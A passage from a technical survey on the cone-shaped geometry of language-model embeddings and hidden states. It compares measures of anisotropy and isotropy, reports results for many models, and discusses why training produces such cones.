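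PR is easier to read than IsoScore in large spaces. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a cloud that uses 2 dimensions has an IsoScore of 0.0002, and one that uses 42 has an IsoScore of 0.01. Rounded to two decimals, these scores are 0.00 and 0.01.

### Measures of both

The partition-function ratio comes from a model of word vectors by Arora and colleagues (2016), in which the sum

Z(c) = Σ exp(c·h)

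should be about the same for every vector c of length 1. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, turned this into a score by dividing the smallest value of Z by the largest, so that 1 means perfectly even. Expanding the exponential shows what the score depends on:

Z(c) = n + Σ c·h + ½ Σ (c·h)² + …

The second term depends on the mean, and the third depends on both the mean and the variance. A low score can therefore come from an offset, uneven variance, or both.

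No formula gives the directions where Z is smallest and largest. Mu and Viswanath searched only among the eigenvectors of the matrix of summed coordinate products, and *SemPA* (2026) still estimates the score from eigenvectors. By this estimate, removing the mean and a few top components raised the score from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe and from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec, two older sets of word vectors. The score also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every vector doubles every exponent in Z, although it leaves all angles and shares of the variance unchanged.

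Wang and Isola introduced the uniformity loss in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) as a quantity for training to reduce. For pairs of vectors u and v scaled to length 1, it is

L = log of the average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²)

usually with t = 2. Since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), only the angles matter. L is 0 if all directions coincide and close to −4 if they spread evenly through a high-dimensional space. Close pairs contribute most to the average, and distant pairs can't cancel them out. This is an advantage over the average cosine, in which a pair at −1 offsets a pair at 1.

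### Five test clouds

Five clouds in 100 dimensions show where these measures fail.

- **Offset:** a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction, whose mean has the value 3 in every coordinate and so has length 30.
- **Dominant axis:** a centred cloud with variance 1,000 along one axis and 1 along the other 99.
- **Opposite cones:** the offset cloud with half its vectors reversed.
- **Clusters:** 200 equal clusters, centred at distance 10 from the origin in both directions along each axis, with a variance of only 0.01 per coordinate inside each cluster.
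- **Constant coordinate:** a cloud whose first coordinate is always 30, while the other 99 have mean 0 and variance 1.

The table gives their values for very large samples, alongside the values for a round, centred cloud. Effective rank is calculated from variances, and the partition-function ratio is the exact version, taken over all directions.

| Measure | Round, centred | Offset | Dominant axis | Opposite cones | Clusters | Constant coordinate |
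|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Mean length ratio | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| κ | 0 | 940 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Top component's share | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 100 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 100 | 99 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 100 | 99 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Partition-function ratio | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
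| Uniformity loss | −3.9 | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −3.8 | −0.4 |

Average cosine indicates that the offset cloud is anisotropic and the dominant-axis cloud is isotropic, while IsoScore indicates the reverse. Both results are correct, because average cosine describes a cloud's mean and IsoScore describes its variance.

Average cosine and IsoScore can also change separately in real models. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, trained nine models further on African languages, in some runs with a penalty on the average cosine. In the final layer of Qwen3 8B, this penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.69, while IsoScore stayed the same to three decimals. In Llama 3.1 8B, a penalty on uneven variance raised IsoScore by 0.027 and lowered the average cosine by only 0.05. That rise in IsoScore is larger than it looks, because in 4,096 dimensions it corresponds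 to about 110 more effective dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio.

The dominant-axis cloud and the opposite cones have nearly the same values on every measure except the uniformity loss. A histogram of the vectors' positions along the top axis distinguishes them, because the cloud has a single peak at zero and the cones have peaks at ±30. For data like the cones, Sra describes the Watson distribution, with density proportional to exp(κ(m·u)²). The square makes u and −u equally likely, so a single κ can describe both cones.

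Measures based on the mean and covariance are the same for the clusters as for the round cloud, although the clustered vectors occupy only 200 small spots. The uniformity loss differs by only about 0.1, because one pair in 200 comes from the same cluster. The cosine between each vector and its nearest neighbour distinguishes the two better, since it is at least about 0.99 within these clusters and typically about 0.4 in a round cloud of 10,000 vectors.

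The constant-coordinate cloud has almost the same values as the offset cloud, but it would become spherical if we deleted its constant coordinate. We can tell the two clouds apart by splitting the average cosine by coordinate, since every dot product is a sum over coordinates. The first coordinate contributes the whole 0.90 in the constant-coordinate cloud, while each coordinate contributes 0.009 in the offset cloud. Parupudi's variance share would miss the constant coordinate, because a coordinate that never changes has no variance.

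The partition-function ratio is close to 0 for all five clouds, so it does not distinguish them. It also depends on scale. Shrinking the clusters tenfold raises their ratio from 0.01 to 1.00, and scaling all vectors to length 1 raises the ratio to 0.15 for the offset cloud and 0.73 for the dominant-axis cloud. Rudman and colleagues write that the ratio is close to 1 for centred data, which holds for short vectors but not for the dominant-axis cloud, where the variance alone brings it close to 0.

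### Too few samples

The table assumes very large samples. A sample of n vectors can't spread over more than n − 1 dimensions around its mean, so small samples make clouds look flatter than they are. Chun and colleagues derived an approximation for the size of this error. When the researcher has every coordinate of each vector, as with a language model, it reduces to

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/n + 1/PR(true)

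In an example from *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026), 256 samples from a round 64-dimensional cloud have a participation ratio of about 51, as the approximation predicts.

The error is largest for spherical clouds. With 1,000 samples from a spherical cloud in 4,096 dimensions, PR is about 800 instead of 4,096, and IsoScore is about 0.20 instead of 1. With the same number of samples, a cloud with a true PR of 10 would have a measured PR of 9.9. A low PR from a small sample is therefore trustworthy only if it is far below the number of samples, n. Meyer and Buys computed IsoScore from 5,000 tokens per layer. With that many samples in 4,096 dimensions, even a spherical cloud would score only about 0.55.

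One of several corrections, by Chun and colleagues, averages only over products of different samples, which removes the main source of bias. They tested it on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, the corrected estimate of dimensionality stayed nearly constant, while the ordinary estimate fell. With a tenth of the sentences, it was far too low, though it still followed the rise and fall of dimensionality across layers.

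Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, instead blend the covariance of a small sample with that of a larger one. Their test cloud has 768 dimensions, with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 along four axes and 1 along the rest, and its true IsoScore is about 0.86. By the approximation above, 700 samples would give only about 0.44. Blending in the covariance of 75,000 other samples largely corrected the error. Blending helps during training, when each batch is small, but a researcher who already has the larger sample can compute IsoScore directly from it.

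*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) represents each token by its average over a limited number of contexts, so some variation between contexts remains as noise. This noise is roughly equal in all directions, which makes the cloud of tokens look rounder than it is. To correct for this, one can split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately, and compute the covariance between the two sets of averages, which cancels out independent noise.

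### Frequent tokens and long vectors

A few tokens make up much of any ordinary text, so a measurement that keeps tokens at their natural frequencies can give a very different result from one that counts each token once. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* keeps the natural frequencies, which describes the vectors a model handles in use, whereas counting each token once describes the vocabulary.

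Suppose the embeddings of a large vocabulary point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. PR is in the thousands if we count each token once, but sampling from a text in which ten tokens each make up 3% and all the others are rare gives a PR of about 110. Repeating a vector adds no new direction, so the sum of the squared frequencies effectively replaces 1/n in the approximation for small samples. The effect on hidden states is smaller because the same token's hidden state varies with context.

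In the word vectors that Mu and Viswanath studied, the top two principal components largely tracked how common a word was. Changing the mix of common and rare words therefore changes the variance along the axes that dominate the measurement.

PR also depends on the lengths of the vectors. In the earlier example of 99 short vectors and one of length 1,000, the long vector brings PR down to 1.0. If we first scale every vector to length 1, PR rises to nearly 100, about the most that 100 vectors allow. Scaling also raises the PR of the dominant-axis cloud from 1.21 to 2.1, but it never changes an average cosine. Raw vectors suit cases where the next computation uses dot products, and scaled vectors suit those where it uses cosines. Parupudi ran every comparison with both raw and scaled vectors and got almost the same results, which ruled out length as the explanation for them.

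For hidden states, researchers must also choose whether to measure the running total or the normalised copy that a sublayer reads. The learned gains in normalisation change the angles between vectors, so measurements before and after it describe different sets of vectors, even if both use only cosines.

### The effect of text length

Averaging hidden states makes longer texts look more alike, an effect that Mitra and Kumar state as a proposition. If two texts have m and n tokens, and all hidden states are independent draws from one cloud with equal variance in every direction, then

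expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = r²/‖μ‖²

The proof applies the cone model to the averages. An average of m vectors has a squared length of about ‖μ‖² + r²/m, while the dot product of the two averages is still about ‖μ‖². Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the formula.

The test with random vectors had ρ ≈ 41 and used 200 pairs of averages. In each pair, one average was over 100 vectors and the other over 100 to 333. The formula predicts a cosine that rises from 0.71 when both averages are over 100 vectors to 0.79 when the second is over 333, and the measured cosines followed this prediction.

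Mitra and Kumar write that the effect of text length grows with anisotropy, but their ρ is the squared remainder divided by the squared shared component, so a large ρ means a weak cone. In a very narrow cone, the cosines are already near 1 and can rise only slightly. Without a shared component, they stay at 0. According to the formula, a given percentage increase in length raises the cosine most when ρ is about equal to the number of tokens. For ρ = 70, doubling both texts from 50 to 100 tokens raises the cosine from 0.42 to 0.59. For ρ = 1, the same doubling raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

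The effect also appears with real text. When Mitra and Kumar compared sentences with their translations in Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two token counts explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity for English and French, and 33% for English and German. They instead recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of dot products among the tokens of one text with the pattern in the other. With CKA, token counts explained less than 1% of the variation.

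CKA may be free of length effects without being a good measure of content. When a comparison involves only a few tokens in thousands of dimensions, the token vectors of each text are nearly at right angles after centring, so the two texts show similar patterns of similarity between tokens whatever they mean. The average CKA in Mistral-7B was 0.9997, close to the maximum of 1.

Diera and colleagues used two simpler controls, centring the vectors and keeping only programs of 200 to 800 characters. The length limit reduced the spread in average program length between programming languages from sixfold to 1.6-fold. Before these controls, a language's average program length correlated with its programs' similarity to English descriptions at up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder.

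Both controls are necessary. Centring brings the expected cosine of unrelated texts to 0 at any length, but the cosine of related texts still rises with length. Suppose that, after centring, each token's vector in two texts of n tokens is the sum of a shared topic component t and a remainder of norm r. The cosine of the texts' averages is then ‖t‖²/(‖t‖² + r²/n). If ‖t‖ = 1 and r = 10, it is 0.09 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.50 for texts of 100.

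Text length can also distort a measure taken within a single sentence. Trott and Rivière centre the token vectors of each sentence, scale them to length 1 and average 1 − cosine over all pairs. If a sentence's K centred vectors have equal lengths before scaling, their average cosine is −1/(K − 1) by Abrahao's proof, so the score is 1 + 1/(K − 1) whatever the shape of the cloud.

Multilingual models scored 0.02 lower than monolingual ones, which Trott and Rivière interpret as reduced isotropy. But the multilingual models also split the two words of interest in each sentence into about 0.7 more tokens in total. For a sentence of seven tokens, the extra tokens alone would lower the score by about 0.016. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the tokens' centred vectors have equal lengths, but token count could account for most of the difference.

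### Which numbers to report together

Describing concentration and isotropy requires at least one measure of the mean and one of the covariance, both computed on the same vectors. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, for example, reports the average cosine and an effective dimensionality at each layer. The average cosine before centring and the participation ratio after centring are good defaults because both are easy to interpret and IsoScore can be calculated directly from the participation ratio.

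Comparing concentration or isotropy across studies requires knowing the model and layer, whether the vectors are raw or normalised, the number of vectors n and their dimension d, how often each token occurs, and whether each vector represents one token or an average. If n is not much larger than d, the participation ratio should also be corrected for small samples, or at least recalculated on half the data to see whether it changes.

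Three more measures cover cases where the basic pair fails. The largest contribution of any single coordinate to the average cosine shows whether an offset comes from an outlier dimension. The share of the top principal component, with a histogram along that axis, distinguishes a stretched cloud from two opposite cones. The average cosine between nearest neighbours reveals tight clusters. For the constant-coordinate cloud, with 10,000 raw vectors in 100 dimensions, the average cosine would be 0.90, all of it from one coordinate, and the participation ratio would be 98, or 99 after correction.

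## Which parts of current models are cone-shaped

*Compression Hacking* traces reports of cone-shaped spaces back to Mimno and Thompson (2017), who found a narrow cone in the vectors of word2vec. Word2vec gives each word one vector regardless of context. Ethayarajh (2019) then measured each layer of three models whose vectors do depend on context: ELMo (a recurrent network), BERT (which fills in missing words), and GPT-2. In GPT-2's final layer, the cosine similarity between the vectors of random words was close to 1.

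Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, repeated the measurement with 500,000 pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. The average cosine was 0.13 for word2vec. Across layers, it peaked at 0.51 for BERT and 0.89 for GPT-2. By this measure, the word2vec cone is very wide, with two random words about 83° apart.

Xingyu Cai and colleagues (2021) found isolated clusters within cone-shaped latent spaces, with the vectors in each cluster spread evenly around its centre. An average cosine over all the vectors cannot reveal this structure.

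Researchers have since measured much larger models, and the results for the token tables differ from those for the hidden states.

### Embedding and unembedding tables

Guha compared the token embedding tables of 45 open models using a single number, ε, which is the average cosine plus two standard deviations. As a rule of thumb, most unrelated pairs of tokens should lie below ε, and pairs such as "cat" and "cats" should lie above it. Random directions in d dimensions would give an ε of 2/√d, or 0.031 when d is 4,096.

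ε is below 0.1 in 31 of the models and above 0.2 in the other 14. Several model families have members in both groups.

| Model | Dimensions | Tables | ε | ε for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 2,560 | tied | 0.208 | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4,096 | separate | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | tied | 0.282 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | tied | 0.294 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | separate | 0.055 | 0.031 |
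| Qwen 3 30B A3B | 2,048 | separate | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | tied | 0.416 | 0.079 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | tied | 0.202 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | tied | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | tied | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | tied | 0.999 | 0.036 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | separate | 0.230 | 0.037 |

Weight tying predicts the correct group for 40 of the 45 models. The exceptions are three large Gemma models, which tie their tables but are in the low group, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which have separate tables but are in the high group. Width alone is a much worse predictor. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 30B A3B both have 2,048 dimensions, but the Llama model, which ties its tables, has an ε more than four times as large.

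Among tied models, ε still varies with size. All the Gemma 3 models tie their tables, and ε falls from 0.416 in the smallest to 0.074 in the largest. Guha leaves the cause of the split open. Gemma 7B is a separate puzzle because its ε is 0.999, just below the maximum possible cosine of 1. Later Gemma models have less extreme values.

Within the low group, wider models tend to have a lower ε, which Guha interprets as a sign that they keep their vectors closer to right angles. Chance alone would produce much of this trend, since 2/√d, the value for random directions, also falls with width. TinyLlama, with 2,048 dimensions, has an ε of 0.063, which is 1.4 times the random value. Llama 3.1 405B, with 16,384 dimensions, has an ε of 0.048, which is 3.1 times the random value, so by that comparison the wider model is further from random.

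A high ε can come from a high average cosine or from a wide spread of cosines, but only a high average cosine indicates a cone. *Kronecker Embeddings* helps distinguish the two cases by reporting the length of the mean vector and the average cosine for six embedding tables. The last column below is half the difference between Guha's ε and that average cosine. Guha did not measure SmolLM2, and the ε for DeepSeek is from R1, which is built on V3.

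| Model | Length of mean vector | Average cosine | ε | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.09 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.282 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.202 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.073 | 0.03 |

The GPT-OSS 120B table has very long vectors and only a slight offset relative to their length. *Kronecker Embeddings* singles the model out as having 60 times the anisotropy because its mean vector is about 60 times as long as that of any other model in the set except SmolLM2. But its average cosine is 0.05, lower than that of Llama 3.2 1B. If all the vectors in the table had the same length, that length would have to be about 98 to fit both the mean vector's length and the average cosine. SmolLM2 is the only clear cone among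 the six models, with an average cosine of 0.45.

GPT-OSS 120B is in Guha's high group because its cosines are widely spread. Their standard deviation is about five times what random directions in 2,880 dimensions would give. For vectors of length 1, the average squared cosine equals 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio measured around the origin instead of the mean. Here the average squared cosine is about 0.05² + 0.09² ≈ 0.011, so the embeddings spread over the equivalent of about 90 dimensions. The variance is uneven across directions, and centring would do little to change that.

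Unembedding tables can be cones even in models that keep them separate from the embedding tables. Machina and Mercer (2024) applied the partition-function ratio, which is 1 for a perfectly even table, to the Pythia models in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. All of these models have separate tables. In the two smallest, with 70 and 160 million parameters, the unembeddings formed a narrow cone. In models with at least 410 million parameters, the unembeddings scored between 0.73 and 0.82, while the best earlier result for any model was 0.52. The embeddings scored close to 1 at every size.

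The ratio also rises when vectors get shorter, so these scores are weaker evidence than an average cosine would be, but they fit the pattern in Guha's data. A tied table comes to resemble an unembedding table, so if small models tend to have cone-shaped unembeddings, small tied models should be in the high group, and they are.

Large models with separate embedding and unembedding tables do not always have an even unembedding table. GPT-NeoX-20B keeps its tables separate and resembles Pythia in architecture and training data, but its unembedding table scored clearly lower for evenness than those of the large Pythia models.

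### Hidden states

The hidden states of current models are cone-shaped through most of the network. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* covers 21 models from five families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3), with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 given earlier come from one layer of each model.

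In four of the families, the average cosine rises quickly over the first layers, stays high through the middle and drops sharply in the last two layers. XGLM varies more, and its 4.5-billion-parameter version dips to 0.57 partway through. OPT and Qwen3 reach 0.99 or more in some layers.

A single model can thus have a spherical embedding table and cone-shaped hidden states. Qwen3 8B has an ε of only 0.060 in its embedding table, but its hidden states at layer 14 have an average cosine of 0.99. Both can be true because a hidden state is a running sum. If the first layers add the same vector of length 10 to random embeddings of length 1, the results form the narrow cone of the earlier example, even though the sums still contain the original embeddings. Guha's proposal to use the embedding table as a stand-in for the whole latent space fails here, at least for the shape of the cloud.

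Models with the same average cosine can differ greatly once the mean is removed. Qwen3 8B and OPT-6.7B both have 4,096 dimensions and an average cosine of 0.99, but covering 98% of the variance takes 3,477 principal components in OPT-6.7B and no more than two in Qwen3 8B. OPT-6.7B is close to the simple model of a cone, whereas in Qwen3 8B the offset comes with extremely uneven variance. All the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters are like Qwen3 8B, while all the OPT and XGLM models need hundreds or thousands of components.

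Cones also appear in models that don't read word-like tokens. Godey and colleagues found high average cosines in at least one layer of every character-level and byte-level model they tested, and the decoder of ByT5, which reads and writes bytes, was among the most extreme. In three families of speech models, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Results for vision models were mixed: two of the four transformers, ViT and MiT, had low cosines in all layers, as did most of the convolutional networks. Because ViT and MiT also use attention, their low cosines are evidence against the claim in the paper's title that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention.

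Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that has no attention layers. It keeps a recurrent state, which it updates at each token. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, measured this state in Mamba-130M after each of ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, quantum mechanics and the stock market. The cosine between the states for two sentences averaged 0.9999, which corresponds to an angle of less than 1°.

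That number is not directly comparable with those for transformers, because the recurrent state is a working memory inside a layer, and a transformer's hidden state corresponds more closely to the layer's output. For outputs averaged over a sentence, Wagh and Singh report cosines of 0.45 for the ten unrelated sentences and 0.997 for 1,500 pairs from a standard test of sentence similarity. Many of those pairs have related meanings, which would raise the cosine, but hardly by that much. The evidence for a cone is therefore strong for Mamba's recurrent state but unclear for its outputs, and it comes from one small model.

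### How far the Pythia models are an exception

Machina and Mercer describe the large Pythia models as the most isotropic transformers known at the time. Part of their evidence is the average cosine between hidden states, computed on text from Pythia's training data. After the final normalisation of Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine was 0.14, so two random hidden states were about 82° apart. Occurrences of the same token in different contexts had an average cosine of 0.50.

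Pythia-6.9B's average cosine similarity of 0.14 is low for a language model, but a sphere would give 0, so the cloud is a very wide cone. By the cone formula, the shared component is about 0.4 times as long as the remainders.

The exception also applies only at the end of the network. In Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine is high in the middle layers, particularly in the larger model, and falls sharply in the last layer and the final normalisation. BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 have much the same profile. In the two smallest Pythia models, the average cosine is low in the middle layers and jumps in the last layer. In Pythia-410M it is relatively low in most layers, which makes this model the best candidate for a language model that is nearly spherical throughout.

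Part of the low final value comes from the normalisation. In the large Pythia models, though not in the two small ones, LayerNorm's bias β has a small norm, both in absolute terms and relative to the gains, so it adds little to the shared component.

Godey and colleagues' title calls anisotropy inherent and Machina and Mercer's denies it, mostly because the two papers consider different layers. Godey and colleagues looked for a model with a high average cosine in at least one layer, and Pythia-6.9B would qualify. Machina and Mercer looked at the tables and the final output, where Pythia-6.9B would not have a high average cosine.

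### The coordinates that carry the axis

A cone's axis can involve thousands of coordinates or only one. Timkey and van Schijndel examined how many it involves by splitting the average cosine into each coordinate's contribution. The table gives the layer with the highest average cosine in each model. RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT, and XLNet is another transformer from 2019. GloVe and word2vec have no layers.

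| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Part of the cosine left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.025 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.056 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.041 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.003 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.120 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% | 0.073 |

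In each of these transformers, one to three of the 768 coordinates account for nearly all of the average cosine. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In word2vec the offset is small and spread over many coordinates.

Deleting the three coordinates would give a higher average cosine than the last column shows, because deleting them also shortens the vectors. In GPT-2, the three coordinates hold at least 86% of the squared length, so the remaining 0.025 must be divided by 0.14 or less, which gives a new average cosine of roughly 0.18 or more. Removing them would therefore turn GPT-2's narrow cone into a wide one, but not into a sphere.

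The table shows that in these transformers the axis of the cone lies close to one or a few of the model's own coordinates. Deleting those coordinates therefore has much the same effect on the average cosine as centring. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of a few such outlier dimensions rather than a global property of the space. This overstates the contrast, because the shared component of any cone lies along one direction, and a rotation could turn that direction into a single coordinate without changing any angle. Machina and Mercer make the related point that the existence of outlier dimensions can depend on the choice of axes.

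Deleting the outlier dimensions is a rougher method than centring, though, because they hold a large part of the variance between tokens as well as the offset. After the researchers deleted one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones, so the deletion largely changed which pairs looked most similar. In GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. It stayed above 99% in the embedding layers of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet.

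*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found outlier dimensions in the last layer of many newer models too, including Pythia-12B, and concluded that they implement a simple strategy of predicting frequent words. Outlier dimensions don't necessarily produce a cone, because a coordinate that is large and positive for some vectors but large and negative for others mainly adds variance. Machina and Mercer found no relation between isotropy and outlier dimensions in the parameters of the final LayerNorm.

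### Very long vectors at the first token

A massive activation is also a huge value in a single coordinate, but it occurs only at particular tokens. Sun and colleagues (2024) found such values, a thousand to a million times the typical size, mostly at punctuation and at the special token that opens a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connected them to two other oddities. One is the attention sink, in which many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, although it carries little information. That token contributes almost nothing to the heads' output, so they are in effect switched off. The other is the compression valley, a stretch of middle layers in which the vectors of a text seem to occupy very few dimensions.

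Researchers ran six models, from Pythia-410M to Llama 3 8B, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The length of the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers. At the same layers, attention sinks appeared and the entropy of the squared singular values fell steeply. This entropy is low when a few dimensions dominate. Layer-to-layer changes in the vector's length and in the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

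A short proof explains the drop in entropy. Let x₀ be the first token's vector, and let θᵢ be the angle between x₀ and the vector xᵢ of another token in the text. The largest singular value σ₁ of the matrix that has these vectors as its rows satisfies

σ₁² ≥ ‖x₀‖² + Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ

This holds because σ₁² is the maximum of (x₀·v)² + Σ(xᵢ·v)² over all vectors v of length 1, and the right-hand side is the value of that sum when v points along x₀. In the earlier example of 99 vectors of length 1 and one of length 1,000, σ₁² is at least 99.99% of the total.

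To test whether the long vector causes the other effects, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the output of the first feed-forward layer at the first token of Llama 3 8B. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with an attention sink at the first token fell from at least 85% to zero. In models such as Pythia-410M, where the massive activation builds up in several stages, they had to remove every stage to eliminate the compression.

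*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces attention sinks to the hidden states. After one particular layer, the first token's vector becomes much longer and points in almost the same direction for every input, and attention sinks appear from the next layer on. The constant direction is expected in a model that starts every text with the same special token, because the first position can attend only to itself and so receives the same input each time.

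A massive activation at the first token is different from a cone. In that example the average cosine is still about 0, because cosines ignore length. For the same reason, dropping the first token hardly changes an average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel used inputs of 128 tokens, so only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token. Leaving out those pairs would change the average by at most 0.03, and the average cosine of GPT-2's final layer would still be at least 0.85.

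Massive activations could, however, explain the uneven variance in Qwen3, BLOOM and SmolLM3. If one token in 30 opens a sentence and its vector is 100 times as long as the others, the difference between first tokens and the rest makes up more than 99% of the variance. One principal component would then pass the 98% mark, even if the vectors of the other tokens were spread over thousands of dimensions. Repeating the count without the first token of each sentence would test this explanation.

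## Why training produces a cone

A language model's vectors start out random and nearly at right angles to one another, so a cone in the trained model needs an explanation. Researchers have attributed it to rare tokens, the optimiser, weight tying, attention, and the way frequent tokens hide the curvature of the data. The first three explanations concern the token tables, and the last two mainly concern hidden states.

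### Rare tokens

At every position in the training text, the model assigns a probability pᵢ to each token i. The loss is −log pₜ, where t is the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Each step changes the correct token's unembedding vector in proportion to (1 − pₜ)h, where h is the hidden state, which moves the vector toward h. It changes every other token's vector in proportion to −pᵢh, which moves those vectors away from h. When "Paris" follows "The capital of France is", the step pushes the vectors of "Berlin", "cat" and every other token except "Paris" in the same direction. Researchers call this the common enemy effect.

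In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer with tied input and output embeddings to translate English into German. Nearly all pairs of its word vectors had positive cosines, while word2vec vectors and the output vectors of a handwritten-digit classifier spread around the origin. They attributed the cone to the many rare words in language. In their data, more than 90% of words each made up less than 0.1% of the text. A rare word is almost never the correct next word, so nearly all its updates push it away from some hidden state. If the hidden states share a direction, these pushes add up and move all rare words the same way.

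They first analysed the extreme case of a token that never occurs in the training text, with all other parameters fixed. They call a vector v a uniformly negative direction if v·h is below zero for every hidden state h. Moving the unused token's vector along v lowers the token's probability in every context. This always reduces the loss, so the best vector is infinitely long. For example, if the hidden states are (2, 1) and (2, −1), then v = (−1, 0) works because both dot products are −2. If there were a third hidden state at (−3, 0), no v would work, because the first two states require v to have a negative first coordinate and the third requires a positive one. In general, a uniformly negative direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states, which is the region that a sheet stretched tightly around them would enclose.

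Gao and colleagues argue that hidden states nearly always meet this condition after LayerNorm, and the formula for LayerNorm shows why. Each output coordinate is hᵢ = γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ, where the zᵢ add up to zero because LayerNorm has subtracted their average. If v has the coordinates 1/γᵢ, then

v·h = Σzᵢ + Σβᵢ/γᵢ = Σβᵢ/γᵢ

which is the same number for every hidden state. Unless it happens to be zero, either v or −v is a uniformly negative direction. RMSNorm has neither the subtraction nor the bias, so this argument does not cover models such as Llama. There the condition holds if the final hidden states already form a cone and all have a positive dot product with its axis.

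Real rare tokens do occur now and then. Let ε be the share of sentences that contain a given token. The loss is then (1 − ε)L_A + εL_B, where L_A covers the sentences without the token and L_B those with it. Suppose that L_A curves upward by at least α in every direction, that L_B curves downward by at most β, and that L_B stays between −B and B. Gao and colleagues proved that, for small ε, the token's best vector differs from the best vector for L_A alone by a distance D with

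D² ≤ 4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

With α = β = B = 1 and ε = 1/10,000, D is at most 0.02. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their best vectors are close together.

BERT provides a natural test because its vocabulary includes 994 placeholder tokens that never occur in its training text. The output side of training could only push their vectors away from hidden states. As the theory predicts, their average cosine in the embedding table is 0.63 with a group of rare tokens but only 0.27 with a group of very frequent ones. The proofs are weaker evidence because they describe the best vector for one token with everything else fixed. In real training, the hidden states also change, and the pushes weaken as pᵢ falls.

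To remedy this, Gao and colleagues added a penalty to the loss on the average cosine between word vectors. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, proved that the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions despite this penalty. Two opposite narrow cones would also go unpenalized, because the average cosine between their vectors is zero.

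### The optimiser

The pushes are only half of each update, because the correct token also moves toward h. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, added up the updates over the whole vocabulary:

(1 − pₜ)h − (sum of pᵢh over all other tokens) = (1 − Σpᵢ)h = 0

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the pull on the correct token exactly balances the pushes on all the others. Plain gradient descent moves every vector by its gradient times the same step size, so the mean of the unembeddings never changes. The mean also stays fixed with momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps.

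Adding the same vector c to every unembedding adds h·c to every score, and softmax cancels any amount that all scores share. The predictions therefore don't depend on the mean of the unembeddings, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that mean is zero.

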